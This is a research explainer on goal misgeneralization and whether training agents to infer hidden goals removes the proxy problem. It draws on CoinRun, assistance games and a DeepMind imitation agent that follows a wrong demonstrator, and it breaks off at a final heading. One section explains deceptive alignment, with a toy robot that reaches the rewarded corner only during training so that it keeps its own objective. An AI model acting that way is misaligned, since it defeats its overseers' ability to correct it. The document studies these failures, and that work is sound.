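# Does training agents to infer goals remove the proxy goal problem or move it?

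## What does it mean to train an agent to infer goals?

In reinforcement learning, a neural network, called the agent, chooses actions in an environment, which returns a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine how it responds to what it observes) so that its behaviour earns more reward. Designers usually write one reward function, which represents one goal, and train the agent on that goal in every episode. To train an agent to infer goals, designers instead use many goals and don't tell the agent which one applies. They reward it for working out the goal from the behaviour of a principal, the person or program it is meant to serve, and then helping to achieve it.

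One reason to train agents to infer goals is practical, since users want the same task done differently. How to unload a dishwasher, for example, depends on whose kitchen it is. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that untrained users cannot realistically engineer a reward function and often find full demonstrations a burden. The other reason comes from AI safety, where the concern is that an agent trained on one fixed goal may learn a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training.

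### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on computer-generated levels with varying layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents got past obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

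The reward function was correct, because it rewarded the agent only for getting coins. But in every training level, running to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. "Reach the end" was therefore a proxy goal, one that earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. An agent that gets stuck in a corner has also failed to generalize, but it does little harm there. A capable agent can do more harm because it can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

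It is hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. In ordinary levels, "move right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests "move right". Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Two parts of the same trained system had learned different proxies instead of the intended goal of reaching the coin.

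Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition. They compare how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-pursuing agents and under a mixture of mechanisms that don't pursue goals. They diagnose goal misgeneralization when the goal-pursuing mixture fits better on average but the test reward is low. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. One of its examples is an agent that follows a misleading partner around a set of coloured spheres. This definition requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. It does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything, and this report uses "goal" in the same sense.

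A distinguishing situation is one in which two goals lead to different behaviour and different reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few of these may not be enough in training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training situations are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some tolerance ε of the optimum rather than reaching it exactly. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with the proxy-pursuing agent. In the original CoinRun set-up, α was zero.

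This result concerns what can happen, and agents in experiments did better than the worst case. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Results were less encouraging in a maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that training always put in the upper right corner. When the researchers gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

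### Varying the situation, then varying the goal

Putting the coin in random places is a case of domain randomization, which means training on situations drawn at random from a wide, fixed distribution. The technique comes from robotics, where simulated experience is easy to generate but never quite matches the real world. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. Their idea was that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may be just another variation for the network. Other groups extended the technique from images to physical dynamics. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces this work up to a robot hand that manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube. By then, the ranges of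 variation grew as the agent improved, so the distribution was no longer fixed.

Domain randomization only helps with the features that someone thought to randomize. CoinRun levels already varied a great deal, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that this kind of diversity was not enough, because none of it moved the coin away from the end of the level. Shah and colleagues list more diverse training data as a possible remedy, but note the difficulty of anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment.

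Training for goal inference varies the goal itself. It uses meta-learning, which means training a network across many tasks so that the trained network can adapt to a new task from what it observes. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with pictures of animals. A standard network that learns to tell cats from dogs can't tell cats from horses. A meta-learning network trains on many such pairs, with only a few images of each animal, and learns what the pairs have in common, so it needs only a few examples to learn a new pair.

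Hoppmann and Scholz divide the methods into two families. Gradient-based methods adapt by changing the weights a little for each new task. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, which inferred goals from a few examples. A network was first trained on examples of success and failure from many tasks (122 for the object arrangements), from which it could learn that the relative position of the objects matters and the position of the robot's arm does not. Given five images of success at a new task, such as a fork lying to the right of a plate, the network produced a classifier for whether any new image showed success. A planner or a reinforcement learner then used the classifier's output as its objective. In a simulated navigation task, agents that used the inferred goal reached the right object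 in 77.8% of trials, compared with 33% and 44% for agents that used simpler measures of similarity to the example images.

In a rope-shaping task from the same work, most of the poor results came from runs in which the reinforcement learner had successfully optimized the inferred objective. The learner was exploiting inaccuracies in the classifier, so the error was in the inferred goal rather than in the optimization.

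### An episode with a hidden goal

Memory-based methods don't change the weights after training, and the argument about proxies mainly concerns these methods. *RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the approach for reinforcement learning. It uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Slow training over many tasks encodes a learning procedure in the weights. When the network is given a new task, that procedure runs in its activations, the temporary values that change with each input. On bandit problems, where a player tries several slot machines to find the one that pays best, the trained network came close to algorithms mathematicians had designed for these problems. With ten machines and 100 pulls, it averaged 83.5 points, against 82.8 for a practical approximation of the Gittins index, a classic solution. With 50 machines and 500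 pulls, it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7.

To get goal inference, let the tasks differ in their goals. Write θ for the goal, h for the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode, and π(a|h) for the agent's policy, that is, the probability that it takes action a after history h. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The training program clears the agent's memory, draws a goal θ at random and shows it to the principal alone.
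2. The principal acts in pursuit of θ, or gives feedback. The agent observes this and chooses its own actions from π(a|h).
3. The program scores the episode by the true goal θ. It can do so because it drew θ in the first place.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that score, and a new episode begins with a new θ.

Since π(a|h) does not depend on θ, the agent can serve the goal only by using clues in h. After training, the weights stay fixed and a human can take the principal's place. The agent can learn about this new person only in context, within one episode or conversation.

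Woodward and colleagues built a small working version, which their companion paper, *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), describes as meta-learning. Two agents, a principal and an assistant, move around a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Each object of the target kind earns both agents 1 point, and each of the other kind loses them both 1. Only the principal, here another network, knows which kind is the target. An episode lasts ten steps. The pair averaged 4.6 points, against 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 when the assistant could also see the target. In a variant where every move by the principal subtracted 0.4 points, the principal began to move very little, and the assistant learned to treat even its lack of movement as information. The assistant then earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points.

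In a test with people, ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, using a version of the game with pixel images and fruit. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of the games with an assistant, it collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games raised the average to 4.7, which was not significantly different from what the assistants achieved with their training partners. So the assistants coordinated well with people, but lost points by inferring the wrong goal.

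Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that, in the ideal case, memory-based meta-learning yields agents that behave as if they held a probabilistic model of the tasks. In this report's notation, the ideal agent acts on the probabilities P(θ|h) ∝ P(h|θ)p(θ). Each goal's probability is proportional to how likely the goal was before the episode, times how well it explains what the agent has seen since. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, illustrate this by training networks to predict flips of coins whose bias is random, with every bias equally likely. After eight heads in ten flips, the ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of 9/12, or 75%, and a well-trained network comes very close to this without changing its weights. The result assumes an expressive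 enough network and fully converged training, and it holds for the distribution of tasks in training. Genewein and colleagues regard today's large language models as implicitly meta-trained in the same sense, on an unknown and far richer mixture of tasks.

### The assistance game

The situation of an agent that must serve a goal it cannot see has a standard formal model, the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title. It is a two-player game in which human and assistant share a reward that only the human knows at the start. A distribution supplies an initial state and a goal θ. At each step t both players see the state sₜ, the human chooses an action aₜᴴ, the assistant chooses an action aₜ from π(a|h), and both receive R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜ; θ). Both try to maximize the expected sum

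E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜ; θ) ],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, though nobody wrote either into the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant needs only two things to choose its action: the current state and its belief about θ.

For a long time researchers could solve only toy versions of assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most early guesses about an unknown house are wrong and reduce the reward. Their method trains a network to predict rewards and the human's actions, then uses those predictions to plan. The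 resulting assistant built about 27% of each house and reduced the number of actions a simulated human took from 200 to 158. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated play. With these algorithms, the human and assistant together earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

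### Why this looked like a remedy

The CoinRun agent went wrong because training shaped its weights around a single goal, and that goal was the wrong one. Training on many hidden goals seems to prevent this error, because storing any single goal in the weights brings no benefit. In the grid game, an assistant that always favored one kind of object would gain a point per object in half the episodes and lose a point per object in the other half, so it would earn nothing on average. Woodward and colleagues tested an assistant without memory, which cannot accumulate evidence about the target over an episode. In the version with no penalty for moving, it wandered about and never collected an object.

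Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the hope with a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot's objective should always be to optimize reward for the human, rather than to get coffee for itself, and it gets better at this as it learns the human's reward function. If the circumstances or the person changes, the robot then has more to learn.

The trained network's weights are still fixed, but they hold an inference rule instead of a goal. This rule is a learned mapping from what the agent has seen of a principal to what it then pursues. The designers intend the rule to be intent inference, which means estimating what the principal wants and acting to bring it about. But training rewarded the agent for results with the principals it met, and other rules might have produced the same results, so the network may have learned one of those instead.

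## Why might the proxy problem return one level up?

The CoinRun agent learned to go right when its designers wanted it to get the coin. An agent trained on hidden goals might likewise learn to copy what a person does when its designers want it to work out what the person is after. Critics of goal inference therefore argue that it relocates the proxy problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training scores only the agent's behaviour, and only in the situations that training samples.
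2. Many different inference rules produce the same behaviour, or nearly the same, in those situations.
3. Which of these rules the network learns depends on the learner's biases and on chance.
4. So the learned rule may be a proxy for intent inference.

None of the steps depends on whether the goal is fixed or hidden. They apply to anything that training shapes and scores by its results, including a way of inferring goals.

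### Why the score leaves the rule open

Write w for the network's weights, π_w for the policy they produce, and V(π_w; θ) for the reward this policy earns in an episode whose hidden goal is θ. Training searches for weights that maximize the average

E[ V(π_w; θ) ]

over the goals, principals and situations that the training program draws. The inference rule affects this number only through the actions it leads to. If two sets of weights choose the same actions after every history that comes up in training, they get the same score, however differently they arrive at those actions.

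*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this point about machine learning in general, with the small qualification that common techniques such as weight regularization, which penalizes large weights, do select on a network's internals, but only very coarsely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about which motivations training favours, builds its predictions on the same idea. It predicts how strongly training selects for a pattern of thought by working out which actions the pattern would choose, then how far those actions help the pattern to have influence in the deployed system.

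Training can fail to settle which goal an agent learns even when the data contain enough clues to identify the right one. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else can turn the lamp on, and training rewards the agent when the lamp is lit. The data identify light as the goal, because the reward always arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light, so they get the same score.

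Shah and colleagues observed something similar in a grid game. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward themselves. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth having. In tests of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, but this agent kept collecting shields afterwards, so it collected fewer apples. Likewise, an agent trained to infer goals needs more than clues to its principal's real intention, because training favours a rule that uses those clues only if ignoring them reduces reward.

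Step 3 is about what decides between rules that score alike. Shah and colleagues name two factors, inductive biases and random effects. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. Random effects include the weights the network starts with. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) measured how much the random effects matter. They trained over 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified version of a maze from Langosco and colleagues, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

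In one experiment, 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which is consistent with a preference for colour over shape. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the network receiving red, green and blue as separate channels. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so some agents apparently found the yellow line through the green channel and others through the red, and the choice was arbitrary. In a further run of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently.

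Bias also played a part, since chance alone would not have made most of the first 100 agents choose the gem. The researchers suspect that the bias came from the background textures, which were not evenly spread across the colour channels. "Colour or shape?" was also the wrong question for many of these agents, because they had learned something that no one had listed as a candidate. The maze agents had a fixed goal, so they are evidence about inference rules only by analogy, but people who list possible inference rules could miss the learned one in the same way.

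### Shah's objection to assistance games

Rohin Shah has applied this reasoning to assistance games in online comments. He argues that training in deep learning amounts to a search for a program that does well on the training objective, and that the intelligence is in the program the search finds. Assistance games are attractive because a good assistant stays uncertain about what the human wants and reduces that uncertainty by watching the human. To provide this kind of safety, the learned program must itself reason this way. But training only constrains how the program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs would behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason as the game's designers hope.

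Shah calls the games themselves "a pretty great framework" and would be keen to develop them if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where engineers write the reasoning themselves. His concern is that a network trained on samples of a game may not solve the problem the game defines. Theorems describe the game's optimal assistant, but a network can earn nearly the optimal reward in training without becoming that assistant.

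Some systems fall between the two cases. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built, for example, combines learned predictions with a hand-written planner. Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in this type of design because training that scores the predictions themselves penalizes a bad prediction even if it happens to produce a good action. They add that the learned predictions remain underdetermined outside the training distribution, so the design doesn't guarantee the intended goal either.

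Writing all the reasoning by hand brings a different risk, because the engineers must specify how human behaviour reflects what humans want. Shah notes that a slightly wrong specification might lead to a slightly wrong estimate of the reward, which could have very bad results if the assistant is powerful. He is unsure how serious this is, because there is a lot of evidence about the most important things people want, such as not being murdered.

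### Three rules in a kitchen

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a simulated household robot watches a principal walk up to one of several objects, here a mug, and stop beside it. The robot then receives a reward of 1 if it picks up the object the principal wants and 0 otherwise. The principal is also the demonstrator, and in ordinary episodes nobody else is present.

Three changes to the episode distinguish the rules. In the first, the simulator moves the mug to another shelf after the demonstration, and the principal goes to stand beside it. In the second, a bystander stands next to a plate, closer to the robot than the principal is. In the third, the principal walks up to a bowl by mistake, stops there, and looks across at the mug.

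| Inference rule | Ordinary episode | Moved object | Bystander | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrator's path | Mug: 1 | Empty shelf: 0 | Mug: 1 | Bowl: 0 |
| Go where the nearest person goes | Mug: 1 | Mug: 1 | Plate: 0 | Bowl: 0 |
| Fetch what the principal wants | Mug: 1 | Mug: 1 | Mug: 1 | Mug: 1 |

The last entry in the bottom row depends on the principal's look. If the principal had given no sign of the mistake, the robot's history would contain no evidence that the principal wanted the mug, and even a robot that inferred intent perfectly would fetch the bowl.

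Suppose that 99% of training episodes are ordinary and 1% include the bystander. The intended rule averages 1. Going where the nearest person goes averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. This second rule fails in every episode that could expose it, yet it loses only 0.01 in average return. If the training algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of 100 episodes, about 37% of batches will contain no bystander (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The worry is that a network scoring 0.99 out of 1 looks fully trained, and the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues on rare distinguishing situations makes this worry precise for goals. But a small average loss can still change what a network learns, since moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun levels improved those agents a great deal.

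Adding more kinds of episode removes some unintended rules but may leave others. If training includes plenty of moved objects and bystanders but no slips, an agent that follows the rule "go to where the principal is standing now" earns full reward without estimating what the principal wants. A network could also combine several such shortcuts, each covering the episodes where another fails. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motivations, calls a set of proxies tailored to the training distribution a kludge, and lists kludges among the patterns that can do as well in training as any other.

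### Holding, pointing and serving

With enough varied training, shortcuts stop working, and a network that still scores well must have picked up the training objective somehow. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this could happen in a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that follows the rules in the kitchen need not be an optimizer, since it could copy a path without searching for anything.

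The network may hold the training objective directly, because training has adjusted the network's own objective until the two match. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal alignment.

Alternatively, the network may build a model of the world that comes to include what training rewards, and its own objective may be to pursue whatever that part of the model contains. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this corrigible alignment.

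The network may instead know what training rewards and pursue it only because doing so helps it achieve something else later. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot in a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two are training episodes, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective to A. A robot that goes to B in the first episode therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training episodes keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

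When the goal is hidden, the network has to infer θ from its observations, so intent inference resembles pointing. The agent's objective refers to whatever its model predicts the principal wants. But a network can also point to the wrong thing. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compares a pointing network to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by people follows a person. He also mentions pointing to whatever a particular human says, or to whatever the human in a particular chair says. These two pointers agree as long as the same human sits in the chair. In the kitchen, "where the nearest person goes" is a similar pointer, which agrees with the intended one until a bystander comes in. Some researchers argue that a correct pointer is easier to learn than a correct goal, but that would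 not guarantee that a learned pointer is correct.

Deceptive alignment raises a different difficulty, because a deceptively aligned agent may infer the principal's intentions very well. Inferring what someone wants does not guarantee acting to bring it about. Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction with a hypothetical scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user, Alice, always met friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant may know that Alice prefers video calls and still book restaurants, because it learned to pursue restaurant bookings.

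Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment: the network's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, the network must understand that training is selecting it for something, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The small networks that played the fruit-collecting game presumably met none of these. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that even transformative AI would be very unlikely to become deceptive in this way unless something unusual caused it. If Wheaton is right, that removes one way goal inference could go wrong, but the argument doesn't apply to the agent that sincerely serves the nearest person.

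### From possible to likely

The four-step argument concludes only that the learned rule *may* be a proxy, not that it probably is, and the case is weakest on how likely this is. The researchers who developed the argument for fixed goals acknowledge this limit. Shah and colleagues write that their analysis doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another, only that both can occur, and that inductive biases will typically make one of them much more likely. They also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise say that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias.

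One argument that the problem is likely to return, not just that it could, relies on counting. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if training can't distinguish between many objectives, only one of which is intended, then most networks that do well in training will have one of the others. A reader's comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that counting arguments are invalid unless they take into account which solutions neural networks tend to find. The objection is a good one, because although endlessly many variants of "fetch what the principal wants" go wrong in some odd circumstance, their number matters little if training almost never produces them. The same counting would suggest that networks should fail on new examples of the kind they trained on, since countless functions fit the training data and go wrong on everything else, but networks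 usually do well on such examples.

Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons to think that learners tend to adopt proxies. Proxies can save computation. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans care directly about things like food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces their chances of reproducing twenty years later. In the kitchen example, retracing a path requires only a memory of positions, while inferring intent also requires a model of the principal. Proxies may also come first in training, because gradient descent favours changes that help straight away, and a model of what the principal wants does not help until the network can act on it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that networks may therefore become good at pursuing proxies first and then, possibly, move closer to the intended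 objective.

But some biases could favour intent inference. Networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, and one general rule may be simpler than a long list of shortcuts for different people and rooms. Hubinger and colleagues, however, expect that some proxies will usually be simpler than the intended objective. Their expectation concerns objectives in general, so only experiments can settle whether the general rule is simpler for a particular set of goals and principals.

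How much the results of training vary from one run to the next also matters. In his talk, Hubinger distinguishes low path dependence, where similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, from high path dependence, where small differences early in training can lead to very different networks. If path dependence is low, carefully studying a few agents would reveal a lot about the others. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, but he takes both possibilities seriously and describes inductive biases as poorly understood. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek fit high path dependence better, at least for small networks and an ambiguous task. If inference rules vary with the random seed as much as those agents' preferences did, a good result from one trained assistant would be weak evidence about another, even one trained with the same code.

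### Removed, moved, or moved and made smaller

Goal inference might remove the proxy problem, move it unchanged, or move it and make it smaller. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each would need different evidence.

Goal inference removes one kind of proxy, a single wrong goal stored in the weights. To show that no proxy remains, researchers would need agents that keep serving their principals in kinds of situations that training never included. They should choose situations where different inference rules would lead to different behavior, and the result should hold across many random seeds. Alternatively, they could prove that every rule that scores well in training also behaves well elsewhere. One clear case of an agent competently serving the wrong aim would refute the claim that its training method leaves no proxy.

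Showing that the problem is as large as before would take a comparison, not just such a case. Researchers could train one agent on a fixed goal and another to infer goals, include the same share of distinguishing situations in both training sets, and then test both agents in new situations. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring goal misgeneralization in general by varying features that never changed during training and recording what fraction of them lead to it. For an assistant, these features might include the number of people in the room or how reliable the demonstrator is. If the agent that infers goals fails as often and as badly as the other, and needs as much extra variety in training to correct it, the problem has moved without getting smaller.

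If training agents to infer goals makes failures rarer, less harmful or easier to correct, the problem has become smaller, but an improvement in one of these need not bring the others. A rule that works for 99 people in 100 has a low failure rate, but it may fail the remaining person whatever they want. Degrees of failure can be measured. In the game with apples and shields, the behaviour of the agent trained on 25-step episodes fell between the intended behaviour and the worst proxy, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The problem could also become larger. An agent that learns a proxy for one fixed goal gets that one task wrong, whereas a faulty inference rule can cause the same error in every task the agent takes on.

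## What did a trained imitator do when its demonstrator was wrong?

Google DeepMind produced more direct evidence about inference rules than the CoinRun and maze agents provide. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that discovers a hidden task within an episode by watching another player do it. Other DeepMind researchers paired this agent with a player that always did the task wrongly, and the agent followed that player too.

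### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves around a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, the program scatters the spheres and draws a random order for visiting them in a loop. The agent earns 1 point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always earns a point. After a wrong sphere, it carries on as if that sphere were its first. It can go round the loop in either direction for the same reward.

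There are (n − 1)! ways to order n spheres in a loop, and two of them earn reward, one for each direction around the correct loop. A random guess is therefore right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five, and 1 in 60 for six.

The order corresponds to the hidden goal θ. The agent can find it by trial and error or by watching an expert, a scripted bot that repeatedly visits the spheres in the correct order. The expert is a demonstrator, not a principal, because the agent earns points only for its own visits. The agent perceives the world through simulated laser beams, which detect objects, their distance and the colours of the spheres. According to the supplementary information to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the network also receives the reward from the previous step, so the agent can detect when it has just lost a point.

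### How the agent learned to imitate

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their agent MEDAL-ADR, after the components of its training. M is for memory, provided by a recurrent network, and E is for the expert. D is for dropout, which means the expert disappears and reappears at random during an episode, so the agent does better if it remembers what it saw. AL is for attention loss, an extra training objective of predicting where the expert is relative to the agent.

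ADR stands for automatic domain randomization, a curriculum that starts with small, simple worlds and widens the range of seven settings as the agent improves. Five of the settings make the worlds larger, bumpier or more cluttered. The other two change how fast the expert moves and how often it comes and goes, but no setting changes whether the expert is right.

The researchers removed one ingredient at a time to find out which mattered. In small worlds with five spheres, agents without memory, without an expert or without the attention loss scored nothing. Those that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres, presumably because most of their early guesses lost them points. Agents whose expert never left learned to follow it but could not carry on without it. The curriculum was also essential for the more complex worlds. A longer preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission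 without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), reports that agents trained on the full range of worlds from the start learned only half as much from the expert, by the measure described next. Agents trained only on the hardest worlds barely learned at all.

### Measuring reliance on the expert

The researchers measured how much an agent gains from an expert by running it in tasks it had never met, under three conditions. Write A_full for its score when the expert stays throughout, A_half for its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo for its score alone. E is the expert's own score. The cultural transmission score is

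CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E.

Three idealized agents show how it works:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert but remembers nothing | E | E/2 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 |
| Follows, then repeats from memory | E | E | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| Finds the order without help | E | E | E | 0 |

The agent in the bottom row earns the most points overall but has a transmission score of zero, because the formula measures reliance on the expert rather than skill at the task.

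The difference appeared when the researchers trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres and no curriculum. The agent first learned to move around and scored little. It then learned to follow the expert, and its transmission score rose to 0.75. In the third phase it learned to remember the order, and the score approached 1. In the fourth, the transmission score fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising. It had begun to try out spheres, work out the order from the results and go round more efficiently than the expert, which passed through the centre of each sphere when a touch was enough. Agents trained without an expert never reached this phase, so imitation seems to have prepared the agent to experiment.

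For MEDAL-ADR, the researchers deliberately prevented the fourth phase. The curriculum made the worlds harder when the transmission score rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. Watching the expert therefore kept earning more reward than experimenting throughout more than 300 hours of training. The preprint describes this choice as expedient, because the project was about imitation, and the fourth phase as a promising subject for later work.

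The training produced a very good imitator. To check that the agent was learning from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a test that Dawson and Foss introduced in 1965 to study imitation in budgerigars. In that test, an animal is shown one of two equally good solutions to a task. Here the solutions were the two directions round the loop. Over 1,000 trials, every correct loop the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. Since both directions earned the same reward, the agent's consistent choice is hard to explain without the demonstration.

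The agent also kept scoring well for several stretches of 900 steps after the expert had left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could learn from recordings of human play too, but these all came from one member of the research team, so they are little evidence about people in general.

### When the demonstrator was wrong

Shah and colleagues then tested MEDAL-ADR with an anti-expert, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. In worlds with obstacles and five spheres, they ran the agent 100 times with each of three bots: the usual expert, a random bot and the anti-expert. The bot stayed present throughout each run. The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere, losing points as it went, and did far worse than it would have by acting at random. Following an anti-expert into ten spheres, for example, earns 1 point for the first and loses 9 for the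 rest, a total of −8. Acting randomly or doing nothing would usually earn 0 or 1.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen similar behaviour in their own tests. When a bot showed a wrong route for half an episode and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. In another test, which appears only in the preprint, the bot showed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent switched with it.

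Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this example, unlike many of the others they collected, arose unplanned from a project with a different purpose. That makes it somewhat better evidence that such failures happen without anyone arranging them. But the researchers chose the anti-expert to expose the failure, so the result doesn't show how often an agent like this would go wrong in ordinary use.

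### Why the penalties did not stop it

The agent received its penalties as an input, and Shah and colleagues note that it could in principle have used them to realize that it was visiting the wrong spheres. It could even have used them to find the right order. If the correct loop is A, B, C, D, E, a bot that visits all five spheres and is wrong at every step must follow the loop A, C, E, B, D, in one direction or the other. Taking every second sphere of that loop gives A, E, D, C, B, which is the correct loop in reverse and earns the same reward. With five spheres, the agent could therefore learn as much from a demonstrator that is always wrong as from one that is always right, provided it can tell which kind it has.

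Bhoopchand and colleagues find the agent's behaviour unsurprising, because it had encountered only near-perfect experts in training. In the terms used for CoinRun, the fraction α of training situations that distinguished "do what the expert does" from "find the rewarded order" was essentially zero, so nothing in training had rewarded the agent for telling them apart.

Training may even have taught the agent to ignore penalties when the expert was present. If the expert is always right, an agent that loses a point while following it has probably made its own mistake, such as brushing against another sphere on the way, and its best response is to follow more closely. The network need not reason this way to learn the habit, because staying with the expert after a penalty would have earned more reward in training than leaving.

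The behavior of one unit in the agent's memory fits this explanation. The unit became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. Penalties weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present. Evidence from a single unit in a handful of episodes is suggestive at best, but it does indicate that information about penalties reached the agent's memory and that the expert's presence changed the effect of that information.

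In theory, an ideal meta-learner weighs each possible goal by how well it explains what the learner has seen. If the experts in training are never wrong, this theory doesn't predict what a network will do when an expert is wrong. Suppose the agent sees an expert go from A to C, then is penalized for doing the same. No order can explain both observations, so every order gets probability zero and the formula no longer determines what to believe. A network could therefore match the ideal agent perfectly across the training distribution and still do anything when it meets an anti-expert.

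### A wrong goal or a missing capability?

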